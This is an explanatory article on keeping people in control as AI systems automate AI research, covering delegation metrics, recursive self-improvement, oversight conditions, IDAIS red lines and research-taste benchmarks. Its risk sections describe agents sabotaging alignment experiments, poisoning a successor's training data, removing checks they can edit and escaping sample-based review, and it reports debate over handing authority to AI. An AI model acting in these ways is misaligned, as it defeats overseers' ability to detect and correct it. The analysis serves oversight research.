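# Human control of AI systems that develop AI: research judgement, lab rules and outside oversight

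## How AI systems came to do much of the work of building AI

AI research automation means handing AI research and engineering work, such as coding and choosing and running experiments, from people to AI systems. In 2023 people still did nearly all of that work. By late 2026 the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were giving a large part of it to their existing models, which help make the next ones. *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It checks the state of a computer, takes an action, looks at the result, and continues until it reaches a stopping point.

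*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how this change happened in stages at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as people at any technology firm did. Engineers then began copying short snippets of code from chatbots into their text editors. From 2025, coding agents edited whole files on their own, and today's agents also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Favaro and Clark add one more stage, dated "20XX?", in which the models build and train models themselves.

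### From research idea to release

Building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) starts with a research idea and ends with a public release. AI has taken on much more of the work in some of the stages in between than in others.

Somebody first has to choose a research direction, such as a new kind of training data or a change to the model's architecture. People did this in 2023 and mostly still do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

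Once people have picked a problem, though, agents can already propose how to investigate it. In an April 2026 project at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute (the computing power used for training and experiments). But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The people's remaining role was mostly to provide research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

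Coding has changed the most. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interviewed researchers in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, coding assistants such as Copilot were widely used, but a person still typed most of the program. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code.

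The 80% figure covers only lines that reached production. Anthropic's leadership has put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The remaining 20% also includes files that software generated automatically. The figure therefore probably understates AI's share of the lines written, but it is a much less reliable measure of AI's share of the work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A count of lines also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

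Before committing to an expensive run, researchers try ideas out on small models. In 2023 a researcher wrote, launched and interpreted each of these experiments. Anthropic now tests every new Claude model on a small version of this job. The model is given code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups, so they are useful for comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same task. Anthropic also sets the goal and the measure in advance, so the test doesn't cover choosing them,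 which is the part of research that the model does worst.

Next, the model learns from an enormous body of data in a large training run, which accounts for much of the expense. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written in 2023, put the total cost of developing a leading model at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions, or even billions, soon. Engineers used to watch these runs and fix faults as they emerged. Agents now do some of the repair work. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days.

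Later training turns the raw model into something that follows instructions and behaves as its makers want. In 2023 this relied heavily on people to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. Models now routinely train on data they generated themselves, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers. The survey assigns 340 of those papers to methods in which a system produces the data or rewards for its own training, and another 318 to the automated judges and checkers that decide what counts as an improvement. For frontier companies, it covers only the work they choose to publish.

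Models also now do much of the work of checking models' answers and reviewing code, which people used to do themselves. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs. Models also help produce some of the evidence about AI's progress. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude.

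Release remains a human decision. At OpenAI, people also decide whether to scale a system up or pause it.

### Degrees of delegation

"AI did it" can mean that a model suggested a phrase or that it ran a project for three days. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, offers more precise terms. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, much as the O\*NET database breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho rate each task from 0 to 5 according to how far they think current AI automates it.

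| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no use | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3: collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
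| 4: leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5: autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The important step for human control is from "collaborates" to "leads". Suppose a model scores badly on a benchmark and a researcher wants to know why. If the AI collaborates, the researcher asks it for a script to compare the model's answers, then reads the output and decides what to check next, and so makes every intermediate decision. If the AI leads, the researcher passes on the question and gets back a diagnosis with a proposed fix. The AI has made the intermediate decisions, and the researcher knows only about the ones he or she looked for.

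Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also notes that it based its task list on how people do research now, and that AI systems might make progress without doing those tasks.

Anthropic also uses the word "lead" for its headline figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three quantities for the public to track, the first of which is how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The company put this share at 26% for August 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, published by the technology site Engadget. In February it had been below 1%. The 26% is compatible with the 80% for code because the 80% includes every line Claude wrote, whether under close direction or alone, while the 26% includes only work that Claude led and people supervised.

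Newer figures became public in a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. The German-language site ai-monitor summarises the letter in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that its researchers now each direct an average of nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents complete, without human help, almost half of the research tasks that last several hours.

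These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's agent-days measure the quantity of labour, including any days agents spend on useless work. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research work, so it depends on how the company calculates the total. Google seems to have published no comparable share, though its AI unit's AlphaEvolve system discovers algorithms that, as Chen and colleagues note, feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

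### Recursive self-improvement

More capable AI can do more research, and the research can produce more capable AI. The AI Security Institute calls this a potential feedback loop, and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for its full automation, with no human intervention needed. People also use the term more loosely for any loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. "Full" recursive self-improvement refers to the stricter sense. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to design better machines than people can would set off an "intelligence explosion".

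Ordinary tool use can look like self-improvement. For decades, programmers have used a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) to compile its own next version. This doesn't lead to runaway improvement, because the programmers write the next version and the compiler only translates it. If they stopped working, the improvement would stop too. The same is true of AI research as long as people choose the problems and decide which results to build on, however fast the steps between their decisions become. AlphaEvolve is an intermediate case because it improves parts of the infrastructure behind AI, but on problems that people set for it.

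Chen and colleagues also distinguish improvement against a fixed outside standard from improvement in which the system rewrites the standard as well. They call the first kind "bounded self-refinement", and nearly all the papers in their survey fall into it. A model that makes code run faster under an unchanging set of correctness checks will eventually run out of things to speed up. A system that can revise its own definition of "better" has no such stopping point, and there is no outside standard to show whether it has improved.

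Concern about the speed of AI progress predates current systems. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities, warned that a burst of self-improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts. The AI Security Institute says progress could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks, and developing and testing safeguards.

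### Three possible futures

Anthropic sets out three ways in which this could go.

The trend might stall. Curves that look exponential sometimes turn out to be S-shaped, and more compute and data may be unable to supply the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Chips or electricity could also run short. Even then, a lot would change as existing models spread through the economy. In the first weeks of a security programme called Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than anyone could patch them. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the ability most in doubt, choosing what to work on, is among the hardest to measure.

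AI might instead do most of the work while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this outcome. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how much faster research could then become. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if AI did nine tenths of the research instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the overall speed-up to ten times. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is worrying for anyone who wants people to stay in control, because the slowest remaining step is the one where a person checks the work, and a company in a race has a strong reason to shorten it.

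In Anthropic's remaining scenario, the models reach full recursive self-improvement. The supply of compute, or how fast the systems find more efficient algorithms, then sets the pace, and people shift to overseeing and verifying what is in effect a virtual laboratory. Anthropic is least certain about what happens here to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Well-aligned models with good judgement might find safety methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound across generations, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

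### Risk before release

Safety testing grew up around a model's public release, when outsiders can start to misuse it. When AI automates research, some of the danger comes earlier, during internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model, often before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's charts list Mythos Preview twice, once for the period of internal access and again for the later release, so staff were working with the model before outsiders could. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents now work simultaneously on Anthropic's internal platform.

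These agents work on the company's most sensitive material, including the code and experiments behind the next model. The main hazards, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, are that people could lose oversight of the research process and that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later systems. This could happen even if the agents had no outside users. For example, an internal model could put a subtle flaw into the training data for its successor. A test at the time of release examines the first model's answers to the public's questions and may find nothing wrong with them. By then the second model has the flaw and may have begun working on a third, so withdrawing the first from the market would not remove it.

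## What it takes for people to be in control of model development

A flaw like that could get through even if a person had to approve every training run, so long as none of the approvers could see it. Control therefore requires more than approval, and here it means that people have three powers over model development and one obligation. They set its direction by deciding what the next model is for and which research to pursue on the way. They understand the work well enough to tell when it has gone wrong. They can stop the work or undo what it has already changed. The obligation is that particular people are answerable for the work, so somebody has to explain a bad decision and bear some of the consequences. Without it, the three powers may well go unused.

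Having a human in the loop is much weaker than having people in control, because it means only that a step cannot go ahead until a person acts. An engineer who clicks "approve" on 400 changes in an afternoon is in the loop for all of them. A colleague who wrote the tests, knows what they miss and can halt the computing cluster may have far more control without approving any individual change.

Control also differs from the model having good aims. A model whose aims exactly matched its developers' might build an excellent successor with nobody watching, but the developers would have no way to find out whether its aims were good or to change course if they weren't. Good aims in one model also don't guarantee good aims in the next, because the next model's aims depend on a training process that the first may have helped to design.

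### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person's oversight of an AI system to be effective, meaning that it reduces risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A person lacks this if the stop button is broken, or if they have a right to object but the organisation ignores objections by default. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that a risk is coming and which action would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the person wants to reduce the risk.

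Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A company therefore can't make a reviewer morally responsible just by putting their name on a form. If the reviewer had no way of knowing that a change was harmful, blaming them afterwards is unfair and won't improve the next review.

The account deals less with setting direction, because it concerns a person who guards against harm from a system, regardless of who chose the system's purpose. This is a large gap in model development, where a safety team could meet all four conditions while AI agents chose the company's research agenda.

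Human oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the setting. Its effectiveness also depends on the work being overseen. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the overseer must be capable, the interventions effective and the errors detectable. An expert with a working stop button can't act on an error that leaves no trace in anything she looks at.

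### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent rewrites 40,000 lines of training code and another model condenses the rewrite into a page. A manager reads the page, finds it sensible and approves the change. She has causal power, since the change doesn't merge if she refuses, but she knows only what the summary contains and has no good way of telling whether she should refuse. She would also have approved a harmful rewrite if its summary had looked just as sensible. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, expects this to become the normal position of people in charge of AI research, with new reports arriving before they have finished the last. The order in which the manager reads things also matters. Sterz and colleagues describe how people who see a system's output first become selectively aware of information that fits it, and one remedy is to have them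 form their own view beforehand. Running the old and new code on the same small job would probably help her more, because the result would be evidence that the agent hadn't written.

A second manager sets goals for a fleet of agents and sees only the exceptions. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds to thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that he placed Anthropic one step short of this stage and pushing towards it. This manager sets the overall direction, but a goal such as "make the next model better at long tasks" leaves thousands of choices to the agents.

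How much he understands depends on what counts as an exception. Filtering can help, because a tool that sets aside the clear cases leaves him more attention for the doubtful ones. But problems that nobody foresaw when setting up the filter never reach him, so his control is limited to roughly the failures he anticipated. Long periods without problems make this worse, because people quite rationally turn to other tasks when an automated system works reliably. This can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

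A team may understand its training run well, see a worrying result and carry on because a month's pause would let a competitor take the lead. The team may still have a choice. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. If pressing the stop button would end the run, the team has the power to stop it but lacks the will, because its intentions conflict, as a hiring manager's do when preventing unfairness means inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. If executives would restart the run within the hour, the button is a pseudo-option, and the executives have the power to stop the run. Better monitoring would not help in either case. Someone with less to lose has to make the decision, or the company has to bind itself in advance.

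Suppose one AI system reviews every change that another makes, and people check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the changes are bad, people check *n* changes, and a checker recognises a bad change with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one bad change is about 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. If one change in 100 is bad and perfect checkers check 100 changes, the chance is 63%. If the checkers recognise only a fifth of the bad changes they see, it drops to 18%. If only one change in 10,000 is sabotaged, 100 perfect checks have a 1% chance of finding it.

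Sampling therefore works fairly well for detecting a decline in the general standard of work, but it is very unlikely to catch a single deliberate act. People have to rely on the AI reviewer for that, and it may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews, especially if both are copies of one model. In this arrangement, people can control the average quality of the work, provided they choose the sample themselves and understand what is in it.

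### From approval to understanding

Rules about AI development can easily require a person's approval without requiring that the person understand what they are approving. The best-known example is the statement from the March 2024 Beijing session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists and governance experts. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

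IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines, on autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The first prohibits AI systems from replicating or upgrading themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it applies to a model that builds its successor as well as one that edits itself.

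The word "understand" does not appear in that red line. Bodkin and colleagues argue that complying with it requires understanding all the same, because approval of AI-written output without comprehension is "meaningless". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. No AI system should build a system of similar or greater ability unless a person explicitly approves and assists.
2. The point of requiring approval is to let people prevent a successor that they ought to prevent.
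3. An approval serves that purpose only if the person would have refused a bad successor.
4. To refuse bad successors and accept good ones, the person has to be able to tell them apart.
5. Telling them apart takes an understanding of the work.
6. So an approval without understanding does not serve the purpose of the rule, and the person who gives it is not in control.

Premise 2 is an interpretation, but the rest of the statement supports it. The red line on deception rules out systems that consistently cause their designers or regulators to misunderstand the systems' likelihood or ability to cross the other red lines. The signatories also put the onus on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines. They would probably not be satisfied with a signature from someone who couldn't follow that demonstration. The word "assistance" also supports this reading,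 since a person who only clicks a button gives very little of it.

An approval is still useful when the person who signs it doesn't understand what they are approving. It slows the development loop down, leaves a record and creates a point at which someone better informed could step in, but it doesn't put the person who signs in control.

Premise 5 is the easiest to challenge, because people often rely on work they don't understand. An airline passenger can't check the engines. The chief executive of a chip company couldn't explain most of the steps in its factories, but people still consider her in charge. Sterz and colleagues themselves say that overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of their situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

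An airline passenger doesn't control the aircraft, but is safe because other people do and have had to prove that they know their jobs. Bodkin and colleagues point to similar regimes for nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and financial statements. But when AI agents write the training code, more agents review it and another model summarises the result, there may be no person who understands the part that everyone else takes on trust.

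The chief executive is a harder case because she does have control. But she has good reasons to rely on her engineers. They can explain their work to one another or to an outside expert, many have track records going back years, and they are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time. A new model has a track record of months at most, and its thousands of copies share its faults.

A machine-checked proof or an independently repeated experiment can justify trust in code that nobody has read. Premise 5 should therefore require only that someone accountable understands the goal, the main design choices and the evidence that the result is sound, and that this evidence doesn't come only from the system whose work is awaiting approval. The argument still holds with this weaker premise, and it no longer implies that people must read every line.

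Bodkin and colleagues ask for more than this, including a thorough understanding of how the implementation behaves, but they too let a team hold the understanding collectively. They don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry knows. That exemption is reasonable, but it limits the comparison with nuclear power, whose operators run systems built on well-understood theory. An AI team could meet the standard and still not know why its model does what it does. It is doubtful that teams meet the standard today, given the evidence that human reviewers are falling behind.

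### Limits that a system cannot rewrite

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue mathematically that no limit built into an AI system is guaranteed to hold if the system can rewrite all of its own code. If they are right, building limits into such a system would not be a guaranteed substitute for human approval.

They study an idealised program that contains a complete description of itself. It reads its own source code *e*, simulates itself for a limited number of steps (*f*), assesses the result with an evaluator (*V*), and passes the verdict and the code to a modifier (*M*), which writes the next program:

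*e*′ = *M*(*V*(*f*(*e*)))

The computer then runs *e*′, which can do the same again. We know such programs exist from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. He proved that, for any computable procedure that turns every program into some program, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that any such self-modifying program can become any other program through a finite chain of rewrites. The core that does the rewriting is difficult to replace, because a program that overwrites the instruction it is executing will generally break. In their solution, the program stores a new core as inert data, redirects its starting point to the new core, and then overwrites the old one, which is no longer running.

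If a program can rewrite itself, any safety rule inside it is code that some sequence of rewrites would remove. An evaluator that rejects every such rewrite does not guarantee the rule will survive, because the evaluator is also part of the program's code. Only something outside the program that the program cannot write to can protect the rule unconditionally. The program also cannot reliably predict the effects of its own changes. Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite will meet a given performance goal.

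The theorem shows only what is possible in principle. Its proof reaches every other program by swapping in an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier designed for the purpose, but a particular program has a particular evaluator and modifier, and follows one path. Without the freedom to swap them, the theorem would be false, because a program whose modifier always returned the source code unchanged would never become anything else. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a safety rule is to disappear, and a good evaluator might keep the rule in place forever. Zhang and colleagues themselves remark that an evaluator restricts the paths a system actually takes.

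The argument also assumes that the program has complete access to its own code. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models have such access to their own weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. But agents at an AI company raise a similar problem even without that access, because they work on the training code, data and tests for the next model and could alter it that way. Whether or not the theorem applies, an agent with permission to edit a check can remove it, so the checks, logs and off switch belong on systems that the agents cannot write to.

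Zhang and colleagues go further and call human and institutional oversight the natural outside boundary, and at present the only one, but they do not prove this. Their own corollary allows for hardware or an external software environment, neither of which needs a person to approve each change. AI systems can also influence the person who approves a change, even though they cannot directly alter her. If a manager decides from a summary, everything she knows about the change was written by an AI system.

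### Whether people should keep control at all

Some researchers want to remove people from the research process entirely. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team withdrew it as planned. Models have improved a great deal since, so the other two papers' failure is a poor guide to what such a system could do now.

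The appeal of automating research is speed. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, hopes for "entire scientific communities of AI agents" whose discoveries build on one another, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). People kept more control over the experiment than "end to end" suggests. They supplied the workshop's theme, picked the most promising outputs at each stage and decided what to submit. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. They are right about the papers, but deciding which results to take forward is a large part of setting the direction of research.

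Another argument for automation is that people may be bad at oversight. Sterz and colleagues review evidence that people miss errors in automated output and sometimes override output that was correct. Companies often build an AI system to improve on human experts and then ask the same experts to supervise it. The evidence is mixed, since human operators have also caught errors by automated systems, but it counts against assuming that a person always makes a process safer.

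Piper objects that the companies plan to reduce oversight just as their models become more powerful. She argues that people don't have enough attention to follow all the agents the companies hope to run, and that the public would try to stop them if it knew. Her picture of hundreds of thousands of agents improving the next generation is a forecast. The shortage of attention is easier to believe, because OpenAI reports that researchers direct an average of nearly six days of agent work each day, which is more than one person can read. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the pursuit of fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is calmer in the same article, noting that models have helped to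 write the code for their successors for years.

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies began to argue about this in public. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who in 2024 imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to people. That would hand over direction, the power that companies still say they reserve for people. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human agency. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He distinguished AI governing society, which he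 opposes, from AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

The safety argument for self-driving cars doesn't carry over well to building AI. Supporters of a handover often use it, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the machine drives more safely. It is a good argument for driving, where crashes are easy to count and each journey adds to the record. But each new AI model differs from the ones whose performance was recorded, a bad model may help to build the next before anyone notices, and AI systems increasingly produce the measurements. Amodei himself makes an exception here, saying that companies may need to slow or stop using AI to develop its successors where human supervision is inadequate.

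Amodei's rivals would presumably agree, so their public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. It is harder to say what adequate supervision would be. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused other executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". It is fair to judge companies by what they do differently, and Anthropic should be judged the same way, since Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development.

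Others think people no longer have this choice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will displace people as the driving force in society. He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who told her that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other. Resignation is a poor argument for a handover, particularly when it comes from the people whose work would bring it about.

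Much of the case for control is that people can catch AI's mistakes, which matters less as AI makes fewer of them. Amodei's other reason doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. He compares rule by AI to autocracy, which might make decisions more efficiently but would still be wrong because it sacrifices self-determination. If self-determination is the reason for control, it matters which people are in control. A few hundred employees who understood and directed every training run would satisfy the definition of control given here, but the public would have had no say. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* partly addresses this concern by calling on developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they build will not cross the red lines.

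## Research taste: the judgement people still supply

People at the leading AI companies still choose the direction of research, partly because models have been worse at it. Anthropic counts research taste among the areas where people have an advantage over its models "for now". While that advantage lasts, a company needs people in the process whether or not any rule requires them. Whether it also keeps people in control depends on how far behind the models are, and on whether supplying taste amounts to control.

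### What taste consists of

Suppose a team wants a model to work reliably on tasks that last for days. A researcher first has to choose a problem. She might decide that the model fails because it forgets early instructions, rather than because it plans badly. She then chooses an experiment, such as training a small model on longer documents. The small model's score rises by one point, and she has to decide whether the gain is real or due to chance. A month later, the gain has been smaller on every larger model she tried, and she has to decide whether to give up.

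A researcher can be good at one of these decisions and bad at another, and the final result won't show which is which. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a run can fail because of any choice along the way, or because of poor execution. Evaluating a choice therefore requires looking at the context in which the researcher made it and deciding what would have made it a good one. This is hardest for the choice of problem, because a good problem can take years to yield results. Existing tests measure that choice only indirectly.

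Taste is valuable because experiments use expensive chips, and a researcher with good taste needs fewer of them to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, turn this into a measure called the compute multiplier:

*compute multiplier = hours of computing the expert needs ÷ hours the model needs, for the same score*

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If an expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Replacing the expert with the model then has the same effect as running the expert's experiments on a chip twice as fast. Having twice as many chips would be different, because extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't add rounds of learning from the results.

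Some of the saving comes from skipping experiments whose outcome a good researcher can already predict. Jaffe and Sherburn described 1,173 experiments to various models, gave them the earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict each score. The baseline was to guess that the last score would repeat, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and that limit. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

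### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so that a model can't pass for a good researcher just because it programs well.

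They keep the real tasks secret, but they published one they didn't use. The researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that text predicts clean text in all nine. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how much German to leave out and how many times to repeat the Zulu.

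Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt set the standard, which is demanding because each model's result is an average over several runs.

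Claude Opus 5.5 beat it with a compute multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 per run, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The margin over the experts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. But the trend looks much less dramatic if you judge models only by their final results and ignore how much computing they used. On that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration, even though models now reach a given score much sooner than they used to.

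The transcripts also show that models are still worse than the experts at some parts of research. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. These differences may partly be habits. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no effect.

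Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained one either, so the result doesn't show that only people can invent. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little time for invention to be worthwhile.

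In a test closer to everyday research, Anthropic went through its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

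Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative had a fair chance of being better. When it ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The other 80% may include ties, since a model that suggested the same good step presumably didn't count as better. If we ignore ties and apply both rates to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers overall only if they chose well in less than about a third of their decisions, and they probably do better than that. The 64% is good evidence that models are improving and could give useful second opinions when a project is going badly, but it is poor evidence that they choose better than people.

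### Choosing among proposals

Before running an experiment, someone has to decide which project is worth the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this choice in AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model's answer counts as correct if it picks the same proposal as that researcher.

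Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did about as well as chance.

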